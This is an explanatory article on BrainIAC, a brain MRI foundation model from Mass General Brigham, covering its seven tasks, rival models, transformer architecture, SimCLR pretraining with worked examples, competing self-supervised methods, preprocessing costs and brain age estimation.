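# BrainIAC, Mass General Brigham's foundation model for brain MRI

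## What Mass General Brigham released, and the terms needed to follow it

BrainIAC (Brain Imaging Adaptive Core) is an artificial neural network that analyzes magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. Mass General Brigham, a nonprofit hospital system in Boston, announced it on February 5, 2026, together with a paper in the journal *Nature Neuroscience*. Its developers first trained it on brain scans without diagnoses or other annotations, then adapted it to seven tasks, from estimating a person's age to predicting survival with brain cancer.

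Divyanshu Tak is the paper's first author, and Benjamin Kann, a radiation oncologist in the hospital system's Artificial Intelligence in Medicine program, is its corresponding author. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*, the funders include the US National Cancer Institute, through two grants, the Botha-Chan Low Grade Glioma Consortium, the Conquer Cancer Foundation, and the Radiation Oncology Institute. NIH RePORTER's *Shared Resource Core 2* shows that part of one federal grant pays for a clinical AI core at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute under Hugo Aerts, an author of the paper. According to Grantome's copy of the grant record, the other renews a Dana-Farber/Harvard program on glioma, a family of tumors that grow from the brain's supporting cells. All of these funders support cancer research, which may be why three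 of the seven tasks concern tumors.

Mass General Brigham's main claim is that BrainIAC outperformed "three more conventional, task-specific AI frameworks". It said the model did especially well when training data were scarce or the task was hard, and could handle both healthy and abnormal brains. Kann expects it to speed up the search for biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and the use of AI in clinics. The hospital system said the model still needs testing on other kinds of brain imaging and on larger datasets. The announcement contains no performance figures.

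The journal paper is cited under two titles, so a search may need both. The announcement calls it "A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis", while *BrainG3N* (Gulluk, Van Criekinge and Gevaert, 2026) lists it as "A generalizable foundation model for analysis of human brain MRI". A search for "BrainIAC" may also return *BrainIAC* (Xu, Addison and colleagues, 2026), which describes an unrelated Oxford tool of the same name for outlining brain lesions.

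### The seven tasks

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, give the same seven tasks as Hugging Face's *Initial release*, a third party's copy of the network on a model-sharing site:

- Scan type: sort a scan into one of four kinds, according to the scanner setting behind it.
- Brain age: estimate the person's age in years.
- Mild cognitive impairment (MCI): decide whether the person has measurable cognitive decline that falls short of dementia.
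- IDH mutation: decide whether a glioma carries a change in the IDH1 or IDH2 gene, which marks a class of glioma with a better prognosis. The network takes two scans of the patient for this.
- Glioma survival: sort patients into longer and shorter survivors, from four scans each.
- Stroke timing: estimate the number of days between a stroke and the scan.
- Tumor outlines: mark which parts of the scan are tumor, a job that specialists call segmentation.

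The tasks vary considerably in difficulty. Recognizing the scan type is easy, and Mass General Brigham ranks it among the simpler ones. The announcement's first sentence mentions "dementia risk", but the list has no task by that name. The closest is detecting mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

### A brain scan as data

An MRI scanner makes images of the inside of the body using a strong magnetic field and radio waves, without X-rays. Doctors order brain MRI for suspected strokes, tumors, multiple sclerosis, epilepsy and many other conditions, and a radiologist reads the images and writes a report (Radiological Society of North America and American College of Radiology, 2026, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*).

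A computer stores the scan as a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell of the grid is a voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel, and its number gives the brightness of one small block of tissue. Gulluk and colleagues, for example, convert every scan to a grid of 160 by 192 by 160 voxels, each a millimeter on a side, for a total of nearly five million numbers.

One visit to the scanner usually produces several such grids, because the operator runs several MRI sequences, which are scanner settings that determine which tissues look bright or dark. More than 100 sequences exist, according to the University of Vermont's *Common MRI sequences*. Four matter for BrainIAC. On a T1 scan, fluid is dark and the anatomy is clear. On a T2 scan, fluid is bright, so swelling and many kinds of damage show up. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from free fluid, so that bright fluid doesn't hide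 a lesion next to the brain's fluid-filled chambers. For a contrast-enhanced T1 scan, staff first inject gadolinium, a contrast agent that leaks into tissue where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down and makes many aggressive tumors look bright.

### Why labels are scarce and scans differ

A label is the correct answer for a scan, such as a diagnosis, an age, or the outline of a tumor. Hospitals have many scans, but labeling them takes experts' time. *BrainSegFounder* (Cox, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tumors were outlined in one widely used collection of 1,251 patients. Programs that had won earlier contests each drew a tumor boundary, an algorithm merged the results, people corrected them by hand, and several board-certified neuroradiologists checked the corrections. For a stroke collection of 655 scans, people traced every lesion by hand and two raters reviewed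 each tracing. When the researchers needed scans without outlines, they could draw on 41,400 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

Other labels are hard to get for reasons other than drawing. Doctors need a tissue sample to learn a tumor's IDH status, a cognitive score takes an examiner's time, and a survival label takes years of waiting.

Scans also vary from hospital to hospital. Pang and colleagues list differences in orientation, voxel spacing, field of view, intensity scale and the amount of skull in the picture. The intensity scale varies because MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue might come out as 300 on one machine and 900 on another. When they trained a network on scans with raw or barely adjusted brightness, training collapsed before the first pass through the data was complete.

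A subtler danger is that a network may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. If most tumor patients in a dataset came from one hospital and most healthy volunteers from another, a network could score well on "tumor or no tumor" by telling the hospitals' scanners apart. Gulluk and colleagues could identify the scanner's manufacturer almost perfectly from their network's output.

### What a foundation model is

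The older approach is to train a separate network for each task on that task's labels. Kann and his coauthors wrote that limited training data and models that do not carry over to other patients and tasks have held the field back (quoted in Murphy, *New AI foundation model offers wide adaptability across neuroradiology*). Their answer is a foundation model, a network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

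The first, general stage is pretraining. BrainIAC's pretraining is self-supervised, meaning that the training goal comes from the data itself and needs no human labels. A simple version is to hide part of a scan, have the network fill it in, and check the result against the hidden part. Gulluk and colleagues do this with 70 percent of each scan hidden. BrainIAC's developers instead used a method based on comparing images.

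The part of the network kept after pretraining is the encoder, which turns a scan into a list of numbers called features. Gulluk and colleagues' network represents the five million voxels with 1,152 features. A useful encoder gives similar features to scans that are alike in medically relevant ways, so that a later task needs fewer labeled examples. Kann gave Hall (2026) much the same explanation in *A Closer Look at the Potential of AI Foundation Models*, saying that a network first taught what a brain looks like can then be adapted with far fewer labeled cases.

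There are two main ways to adapt an encoder. In fine-tuning, developers continue to train the whole encoder on labeled examples of one task, so every task ends up with its own altered copy. The alternative is a frozen encoder: nothing in it changes, and only a small added part learns the task. The plainest such part is a linear probe, a single layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

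score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here the f's are the features, and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. A formula this simple can learn very little, so if it works, the features already contained the information in an easily readable form.

Whether a model is frozen or fine-tuned can change its results substantially. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both on their own brain MRI model, BrainDINO, in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*. Fine-tuning cut the model's average error on brain age from 5.54 to 3.29 years. It made no clear difference in telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and it worsened detection of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) from a small number of labeled scans because the network overfitted, learning the quirks of those few examples. Wu and colleagues note that BrainIAC's developers fine-tune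 the full network. A poor result from a frozen BrainIAC is therefore evidence against its features, but it does not directly refute a claim about the fine-tuned model.

Unlike newer systems, BrainIAC does not converse; it returns a number, a category or an outline. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presented one of these newer systems, Neuro-VL, in November 2026. Neuro-VL was trained on nearly one million imaging studies from routine care, and it answers questions about a scan and writes full radiology reports.

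### Three ways to keep score

For yes-or-no tasks such as IDH mutation, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients with the mutation, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two without it, the patient with the mutation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Hall reports an AUC of 79 percent (0.79) for BrainIAC on IDH mutation. The share of patients who get the right answer depends on where doctors set the cutoff between "yes" and "no", which the AUC does not specify, so this figure does not mean that 79 percent of patients get the right answer.

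The measure for brain age and stroke timing is the mean absolute error, the average size of the error in the units of the prediction. If three people are 30, 50 and 70 years old and the model predicts 34, 48 and 76, its errors are 4, 2 and 6 years, and the mean absolute error is 4 years. How good a given error is depends on the spread of ages in the group. Predicting 50 for all three people would give a mean absolute error of about 13 years, but in a group aged 48 to 52 the same prediction would be off by two years at most. Hall gives BrainIAC's mean absolute errors as 6.55 years for age and 38.87 days for stroke timing.

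The Dice score measures how closely a model's outline matches the true one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the true tumor fills 120 voxels and the model marks 80, 70 of them correctly, the score is 2 × 70 / (120 + 80) = 0.70.

### The three rivals

BrainIAC was compared with MedicalNet, BrainSegFounder and "Scratch". The first two are general pretrained networks, while "Scratch" is the usual shorthand for a network with no pretraining, which starts from random values and trains only on the labeled examples of the task at hand. Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* repeated the statement that BrainIAC beat three task-specific frameworks, but "task-specific" really fits only "Scratch". Hall, writing for the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging, named the three and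 called them all foundation models, which is wrong for "Scratch".

Beating the network trained from scratch would show that pretraining helped, provided that both networks had the same design and labels. This is the most basic test, and pretrained networks don't always pass it. In a experiment on outlining stroke damage in *Combining General and Domain-Specific Pretext Tasks for Brain MR Image Segmentation* (2026), a network first trained to estimate brain age reached a Dice score of 0.063 with ten labeled cases, against 0.186 for one trained from scratch. The gap had closed by 45 cases, and a network pretrained on a mixture of tasks did better than either when labels were few. Pang and colleagues found that pretraining helped, which is the more usual result. Their encoders reached an AUC of 0.88 against 0.79 from scratch for IDH mutation, and 0.75 against 0.67 for cognitive impairment. However,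 they picked their best encoder for each task, which somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining.

BrainIAC is also compared with MedicalNet, which was trained on labeled scans of many organs. In *Med3D*, Chen, Ma and Zheng (2019) trained it on expert outlines for about 1,600 cases from eight public collections of MRI and CT (X-ray-based) scans, covering the brain, heart, liver, prostate, pancreas, spleen and other targets. When they adapted it to new lung and liver tasks, it learned about ten times faster than a network trained from scratch. If BrainIAC outperformed MedicalNet, that would suggest that training on many unlabeled brain scans prepares a model better for brain tasks than training on fewer labeled scans of many organs. However, the two models also differ in age and design, so the better result could not be attributed to the data alone.

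Of the models BrainIAC is compared with, BrainSegFounder is the most similar. Cox and colleagues also pretrained it without labels, first on scans of the 41,400 mostly healthy Biobank participants and then on scans of patients with tumors or strokes. Because both models use self-supervised learning on brain MRI, a better result for BrainIAC would be some evidence in favor of its particular mix of scans and training method. The fairest comparison is on outlining, the task BrainSegFounder was built for. Comparisons on brain age or survival put it at a disadvantage.

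Outside evidence supports the ranking of the pretrained models. Gulluk and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders of BrainIAC, BrainSegFounder and MedicalNet, using the same scans and code, on eight tasks. BrainIAC outperformed MedicalNet on all eight and BrainSegFounder on six. For tumor grade, the AUCs were 0.86 for BrainIAC, 0.80 for BrainSegFounder and 0.76 for MedicalNet. BrainSegFounder tied with BrainIAC on scan type and was slightly better at distinguishing men's brains from women's. Gulluk and colleagues acknowledge that the models were pretrained on different shares of the test collections, so part of each gap may come from that overlap.

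None of these comparisons tests BrainIAC against the best tool for a single job, which is what most readers would take "task-specific" to mean. For outlining tumors, the obvious candidate is nnU-Net, a segmentation network whose variants have done well in public contests, according to Cox and colleagues. It is not among the three competing models that Hall names.

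## How BrainIAC learns from unlabeled scans

BrainIAC's encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them all together. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design for photographs. It used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and fed it small squares of a picture instead of words. BrainIAC uses cubes because a scan has depth. The dimensions listed in the copy on Hugging Face are enough to trace one scan through the network.

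### From a scan to 768 numbers

Before BrainIAC learns from a scan, software removes the skull, aligns the brain with a standard template, and corrects the gradual variations in brightness that the scanner leaves across the image. It then shrinks the scan to 96 voxels a side and rescales the brightness by subtracting the average of the brain's voxels and dividing by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread). For example, a tissue might measure 300 on a scanner where the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 50, and 900 on one where the average is 600 and the standard deviation is 150. Both values become 2, which removes the difference in scale between the scanners.

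The network then cuts the grid into cubes of 16 voxels a side. Since 96 / 16 = 6, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cubes, each holding 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 brightness values. A table of learned weights turns the 4,096 values into a list of 768 numbers, and the network adds another 768 learned numbers that mark the cube's position in the grid. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, these position numbers carry no information about the layout at the start, so the network must learn from examples which patches are neighbors.

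The 216 lists pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, updates each cube's list with a weighted mix of information from all 216 cubes, with weights that depend on what the cubes contain. Even in the first layer, the list for a cube on the left side of the brain can therefore include information from its mirror image on the right. In the second step, a small network expands each list to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768.

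The last layer still outputs 216 lists, and the released model uses only the one for the first cube. That cube is in a corner of the grid and is probably blank after the skull is removed. Its list can still summarize the scan, because 12 rounds of attention can carry information from the whole brain into any position. For their summary, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used an extra list that doesn't belong to any patch.

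The size of the network follows from these dimensions:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a cube into 768 numbers | 4,096 × 768 | 3.15 million |
| Marking positions | 216 × 768 | 0.17 million |
| Attention (four tables per layer) | 12 × 4 × 768 × 768 | 28.31 million |
| Expanding and compressing | 12 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 56.62 million |
| Total | | 88.25 million |

About 0.1 million smaller constants bring the total to 88.4 million, the figure on Hugging Face. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (Hollet, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.3 million. The 12 layers match those of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' smallest model, which has 86 million weights. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row, because a cube of 4,096 values needs a bigger table of weights than a square of 16 by 16 colored pixels.

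### What the resizing loses

Shrinking a scan to 96 voxels a side removes detail, and how much depends on the field of view, the block of space that the scan covers. *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (Kaczmarek, Szeto and colleagues, 2025) used a template grid of 193 by 229 by 193 voxels, each a millimeter on a side, for a similar model. Shrinking a scan on that grid to 96 voxels a side would produce voxels of 2.0 by 2.4 by 2.0 millimeters, or about 9.6 cubic millimeters each, and reduce 8.5 million values to 0.88 million. The brain would also look about 16 percent shorter from front to back, relative to its width, because the longest side shrinks the most.

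Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a lesion can be as small as three of the original voxels and may blur or vanish at lower resolution. On the assumed grid, a lesion that size would fill less than a third of one new voxel. If the resizing averaged the tissue evenly, the lesion's contrast with its surroundings would drop to about 31 percent of its original value. A large tumor or an enlarged fluid chamber would still be easy to see. A tighter field of view would reduce the loss. Kaczmarek and colleagues trimmed their scans to 150 by 192 by 192 voxels, and shrinking from that size gives voxels of 6.25 cubic millimeters.

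The small grid reduces computation. Attention relates every cube to every other, which makes 216 × 216 = 46,656 pairs in each layer. Pang and colleagues used cubes of the same size but kept scans at 192 voxels a side, which gave 1,728 cubes and almost three million pairs, 64 times as many.

### SimCLR, step by step

Training has to find useful values for the 88 million weights without any labels. BrainIAC's developers used SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed on photographs. It belongs to the family of contrastive methods, which train a network to tell matching pairs of images from non-matching ones. One round of training goes like this:

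1. Take a batch of N scans and make two randomly altered copies of each, 2N copies in all.
2. Run every copy through the encoder to get its features.
3. Pass the features through a small extra network, the projection head, which produces a shorter list called z (64 numbers long in Kaczmarek and colleagues' version).
4. Measure how similar each z is to every other z in the batch.
5. Compute a loss, a number that is low when the two copies of a scan resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and adjust all the weights slightly to lower it.

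After many rounds the developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

The alterations matter a great deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues cropped each scan to a random block, sometimes less than 1 percent of its volume, and enlarged the block to full size. They flipped half the copies, rotated half by up to 45 degrees, and changed brightness and contrast in most of them. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a contest entry that used nearly the same alterations, but with larger blocks. BrainIAC's alterations may differ in detail.

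For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, −1 if they are opposite. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction inside the brackets works like a probability, the chance of picking the right partner out of all the candidates. The batch's loss is the average over all 2N copies.

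For example, a batch of two scans, A and B, has copies A1, A2, B1 and B2. If τ is 0.5 and A1's similarity is 0.8 to A2, 0.3 to B1 and 0.1 to B2, the fraction for A1 is exp(1.6) / [exp(1.6) + exp(0.6) + exp(0.2)] = 4.95 / 8.00 = 0.62, and −log 0.62 is 0.48 (with natural logarithms).

| Copy | Similarity to partner | Similarity to the other scan's copies | Fraction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
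| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B2 | 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The average loss is 0.52. If the network produced equal similarities for all copies, each fraction would be one third and each loss would be 1.10, so the network has learned something. B1 has the highest loss, and the next adjustment will mostly pull it toward B2 and push it away from A's copies. A lower temperature puts even more weight on the copies with the highest loss. At τ = 0.1, the same similarities give A1 a loss of 0.008 and B1 a loss of 0.066, which is almost nine times as much. At τ = 0.5, B1's loss was less than one and a half times A1's.

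In a batch of N scans, each copy has 2N − 2 wrong candidates. A batch of two scans is easy because each copy has only two. The contest entry used batches of 120 scans, which gives 238 wrong candidates, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used up to 8,192 photographs, which gives 16,382. Batches that large are impractical for most groups working with 3D scans because the scans take up so much memory.

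### What the loss rewards, and what it may discard

The loss favors features that survive the alterations and still distinguish one scan from another, such as the shape of an individual's brain. It takes no account of disease. Two patients with the same kind of tumor count as a non-matching pair, and the loss pushes their features apart just as it would for a patient and a healthy volunteer. If a batch contains two different scans of one patient, it pushes those apart too. Kaczmarek and colleagues drew only one scan per patient in each pass through the data, mainly to keep heavily scanned patients from dominating, which also makes these same-patient pairs rare.

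Training encourages the network to ignore whatever the alterations change. Stretching random blocks to full size makes absolute size unreliable, yet shrinkage is one of the main signs of aging and dementia on MRI. Flips that swap left and right, as in the contest entry, make the side of a lesion irrelevant. Changing the brightness usefully trains the network to disregard the scanner's arbitrary scale, but some lesions show up mainly as a change in brightness. Cropping may be the most serious problem for tumors. If one block contains the tumor and the other block from the same scan misses it, the loss is still lower when their features are similar, and the easiest way to make them similar is to give the tumor little weight.

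The network may also learn shortcuts. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph tend to share colors, so a network could match them by color alone and learn little about the objects. To prevent this, they distorted the colors at random. The brightness changes in the MRI versions serve the same purpose, but they don't remove other traces of the scanner, such as noise grain or edge sharpness. Both copies of a scan carry those traces, so the network can lower its loss by encoding them.

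The projection head reduces some of this loss of information. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues added rotations to the alterations, then tested whether a classifier could tell how far an image had been turned. The classifier was right 67.6 percent of the time using the encoder's features but only 25.6 percent of the time using the output of the head, which comes one step later. Guessing among the four angles would be right 25 percent of the time. The head had lost almost all the information about rotation while the encoder kept a good part of it, which is the reason for discarding the head. Fine-tuning can recover more of this information than a linear probe can.

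### One encoder, seven tasks

For four of the tasks (scan type, brain age, cognitive impairment and stroke timing), BrainIAC converts one scan into 768 features, and a small part added for the task turns them into an answer. If the answer is a single number, that part can be a linear layer with 768 weights and one constant.

The encoder takes one scan at a time, so it processes the IDH task's two scans (FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1) and the survival task's four separately, using the same weights. Each scan produces a list of 768 numbers, and the lists are then combined. Hollet and colleagues joined the two IDH lists end to end, which gave 1,536 numbers per patient. Joining four lists would give 3,072. Averaging the lists instead would keep the length at 768.

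*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) notes that such single-sequence encoders have the advantage of learning from scans of any type, without needing a complete set for every patient. This matters when the data come from many hospitals with different scanning practices. However, the encoder never processes two sequences of the same brain together, so it cannot relate them voxel by voxel, and they can be compared only through their summaries.

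The 768 numbers that summarize a whole brain cannot specify a tumor's boundary. To outline tumors, the developers attach a decoder called UNETR, which takes the lists of numbers for all 216 cubes from several layers of the network and builds them up step by step into a full-size map showing which areas are tumor.

BrainIAC's code repository offers a base model and separate versions trained for individual tasks, so a user who wants several different predictions about a patient has to run several networks.

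### How many scans

Published descriptions of BrainIAC give different amounts of training data. Mass General Brigham wrote under its headline that the model was "trained and validated on nearly 49,000" scans, but further down wrote that the researchers pretrained it on multiple datasets and then validated it on 48,965 scans across the seven tasks. Harvard Gazette shortened this to say that the model was trained on nearly 49,000 scans. Hollet and colleagues, summarizing the journal paper for their benchmark, put the pretraining data at 32,000 scans.

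The figure of 48,965 appears to be the total number of scans in the whole project, with about 32,000 unlabeled scans used for pretraining and the remaining 17,000 or so, which have labels, used to adapt and test the model on the seven tasks. This is an inference, but it would contradict the line under the headline if there were 48,965 test scans on top of the 32,000 for pretraining. If so, 32,000 is the number to compare with other foundation models' pretraining data.

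Repeat scans of the same brain also add much less variety than scans of new brains. Ergün and colleagues' 58,781 scans come from 8,769 people, nearly seven each, while Kaczmarek and colleagues' 44,958 come from 18,759 patients.

By either count this is little data for a vision transformer. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Convolutional networks, an older design, slide small filters across an image, so they don't have to learn that neighboring pixels matter. The transformer matched or beat them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million photographs. Because transformers need so much data, Kaczmarek and colleagues chose a convolutional network for their SimCLR model. In their tests without pretraining, it distinguished men's brains from women's with an AUC of 0.988,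 compared with 0.876 for a small transformer. Brain scans resemble one another far more than photographs do, so a transformer may need fewer of them, but nobody has shown that 32,000 are enough for it to perform at its best.

### Other ways to train without labels

Contrastive learning is one of several self-supervised methods in use for brain MRI, and most of the newer models have chosen something else.

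In masked reconstruction, the network fills in hidden parts of the scan, and the loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true voxels. Training uses no image pairs and no random brightness changes that the network must learn to ignore. To predict the hidden voxels well, the network must represent where structures are and what the tissue looks like in detail. The drawback is that it also uses capacity on detail without medical meaning, such as noise.

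Latent prediction also hides parts of the scan, but the network predicts the features of the hidden part instead of its voxels. The target features come from a second copy of the encoder, called the teacher, whose weights slowly follow those of the encoder being trained. In Pang and colleagues' version, each step updates the teacher's weights to a weighted average of 99.925 percent their old values and 0.075 percent the trained encoder's. Because the target is a summary, the network can leave out unpredictable detail.

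Self-distillation also uses a teacher, but without masking. The teacher and student receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The method resembles SimCLR without the non-matching pairs, so it never pushes apart the representations of two patients with the same disease.

Mazher, Parker and Alexander (2026), in *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI*, used self-distillation to train BrainFound, a model that differs greatly from BrainIAC. It processes each flat slice of a scan separately from its neighbors. It can take T1, T2 and FLAIR images together, stacked like the color channels of a photograph. It started from DINOv2, a network already trained on about 140 million ordinary photographs, and was then trained on some 10,000 brain scans. Starting from DINOv2 accounts for much of its performance. In grading gliomas, BrainFound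 reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.704 for DINOv2 without the brain scans and 0.634 for the same design trained only on brain scans. Mazher and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining data included the training portions of the test collections, which may inflate the results slightly. *BrainDINO* (2026) applies the same family of methods to 6.6 million slices.

Which method is best? The direct comparisons contradict one another:

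- Mazher and colleagues compared five methods on Alzheimer's disease and tumor grading. Self-distillation came first on both, masked reconstruction was close behind, and SimCLR was weaker.
- Kaczmarek and colleagues found SimCLR better than masked reconstruction on all four of their tasks. With frozen encoders, the AUCs for Alzheimer's disease were 0.904 and 0.539. However, their SimCLR model was a convolutional network and their reconstruction model a transformer, so the gap reflects the design as well as the training method.
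- Ergün and colleagues found masked reconstruction generally better than basic latent prediction.
- Pang and colleagues got their best results on several tasks with latent prediction.

Ergün and colleagues offer the most useful explanation, that the best method depends on the kind of signal a task needs. Adding a penalty for errors in fine detail to the reconstruction loss helped most with Alzheimer's disease and tumor grading, and less with mild cognitive impairment and autism. On that view, no single ranking of training methods holds for every task, and any method used for a model meant for seven quite different tasks will suit some of them poorly. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that BrainIAC's combination of SimCLR and a transformer was the strongest choice available. Kaczmarek and colleagues got their good results with SimCLR using a network that wasn't a transformer.

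Pretraining sets have also grown. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model called Alcmaeon to reconstruct more than 425,000 scans and maps computed from scans, about 13 times the size of BrainIAC's pretraining set. They built versions with 33 million to 676 million weights, and the larger ones performed only modestly better, which suggests that BrainIAC's size of 88 million weights is not its main limitation.

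Alcmaeon's developers focused mostly on how to update a model after its release. BrainIAC went through pretraining once, and further training on new kinds of scans can damage what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mamalakis and colleagues trained Alcmaeon on healthy aging, then neurodegeneration, then developmental and psychiatric scans, and finally tumors. After each stage, they locked the parts of the network that mattered most for it. They then measured how faithfully the model could still reconstruct scans from the earlier stages, in decibels, where higher is better. After the tumor stage, the locked model scored 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3 on the three earlier groups, compared with 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2 for an established method that only discourages changes to important weights. However, the locked model did worse than the alternatives on a different measure,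 which compares image structure, especially when the number of scans per input changed between stages.

The models' pretraining data differ widely in amount and form:

| Model | Training goal | Pretraining data | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | Contrastive | About 32,000 scans | 3D |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues | Contrastive | 44,958 scans | 3D |
| Ergün and colleagues | Reconstruction; latent prediction | 58,781 scans | 3D |
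| Pang and colleagues | Reconstruction; latent prediction | 20,000 scans | 3D |
| BrainFound | Self-distillation | About 10,000 scans, after 140 million photographs | 2D slices |
| BrainDINO | Self-distillation | 6.6 million slices from about 51,000 scans | 2D slices |
| Alcmaeon | Reconstruction | More than 425,000 scans and derived maps | 3D |

### How much preparation a scan needs

BrainIAC's preparation steps are standard in brain imaging research, but they take time and can go wrong. Skull removal, for example, may fail near a tumor. Pang and colleagues tested how much of this preparation is useful. They drew 20,000 scans from 26 public datasets and prepared them at eight levels, P0 to P7. At each level they tried to train the same transformer twice, once with masked reconstruction and once with latent prediction. They tested the trained models on predicting IDH mutation, cognitive impairment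 and brain age, and on outlining tumors.

| Level | Preparation | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Crop or pad to a fixed size | 1.9 |
| P1 | P0, plus uniform orientation and voxel spacing | 3.4 |
| P2 | P1, plus clipped and rescaled brightness | 4.9 |
| P3 | P2, plus correction of brightness drift | 60.1 |
| P4 | P2, plus skull removal | 31.9 |
| P5 | P2, plus simple alignment to a template | 6.7 |
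| P6 | P2, plus flexible warping onto a template | 178.5 |
| P7 | P2, plus drift correction, skull removal and simple alignment | 89.1 |

Training collapsed at P0 and P1, so P2 was the lightest level of preparation that worked. To compare it with the other levels, Pang and colleagues expressed each result as a percentage of the best level's result and averaged over the four tasks. Choosing the best level for each task instead of P2 raised this score by only 3.4 percentage points for masked reconstruction and 1.8 for latent prediction. Even these gains are overstated, because they chose the best levels after seeing the results. Of 24 comparisons with P2, one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The clearest sign of a benefit from heavier preparation was in the cognitive impairment task.

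The differences in running time are much easier to detect. Processing 20,000 scans one after another would take about 27 hours at P2 and nearly 21 days at P7.

BrainIAC's preprocessing is closest to P7. If the finding carries over to BrainIAC, its developers could have skipped most of the preprocessing during pretraining and lost little performance on most tasks. This is a guess, because Pang and colleagues did not test a contrastive method. However, SimCLR's random crops and rotations already partly undo the alignment to a template. Anyone using the released weights still has to run the full preprocessing on each new scan, because the network was trained only on scans prepared that way.

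## Estimating brain age

Brain age is the age that a model estimates from a brain scan. If a 60-year-old's scan resembles those of typical 67-year-olds, their brain age is 67, and the gap between the two ages is +7 years. The gap is of interest because researchers assume that healthy brains develop and age along predictable lines, so a departure from those lines may point to disease, as *Optimising brain age estimation through transfer learning* (Wood, Townend and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper cites studies that link an older-looking brain to many neurological and psychiatric conditions and to people's later health.

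### Learning what is normal

Age is one of the easiest labels to obtain in medicine because every hospital record contains it. The network estimates a person's age from the scan, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average error. Choosing whose scans to train on is harder. A network that learned from many people with dementia would treat shrunken brains as normal for old age, so the gap between estimated and actual age would no longer indicate abnormal aging. Developers therefore try to train only on healthy people.

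Wood and colleagues began with 81,936 examinations from two London hospital groups. Neuroradiologists marked 5,000 written reports as normal or abnormal for the patient's age, and a program trained on these reports picked out 22,302 normal examinations. Shrinkage beyond what is usual at a given age counted as abnormal. They then trained five networks, each for a different kind of scan, on up to 18,890 of these examinations, and each network reached a mean absolute error of 4.0 years or less. The group used hospital scans because research volunteers and their high-quality scans don't represent ordinary patients well.

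### Doubts about the gap

In a healthy person, the gap is the model's error. Hall's figure for BrainIAC is 6.55 years. If that held for healthy people, a typical one would show a gap of about that size in either direction, so a doctor could learn very little from a five-year gap in a single patient. Individual errors largely cancel out when averaged over a group. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 8.2 years, and the average gap of 400 people has a standard error of 8.2 / √400 = 0.4 years. Research on groups can therefore detect differences that are far too small to use in one patient. Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* that their model overestimated the ages of dementia patients in most age bands. The effect was weaker in people with mild cognitive impairment.

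The gap also depends on actual age. When a scan leaves age uncertain, a model minimizes its expected error by predicting closer to the middle of the ages in its training data, so it tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. In *The brain age gap as a predictor of alcohol initiation in adolescence*, the correlation between the raw gap and actual age was −0.39. A comparison of older patients with younger volunteers could therefore show a difference in the gap unrelated to illness.

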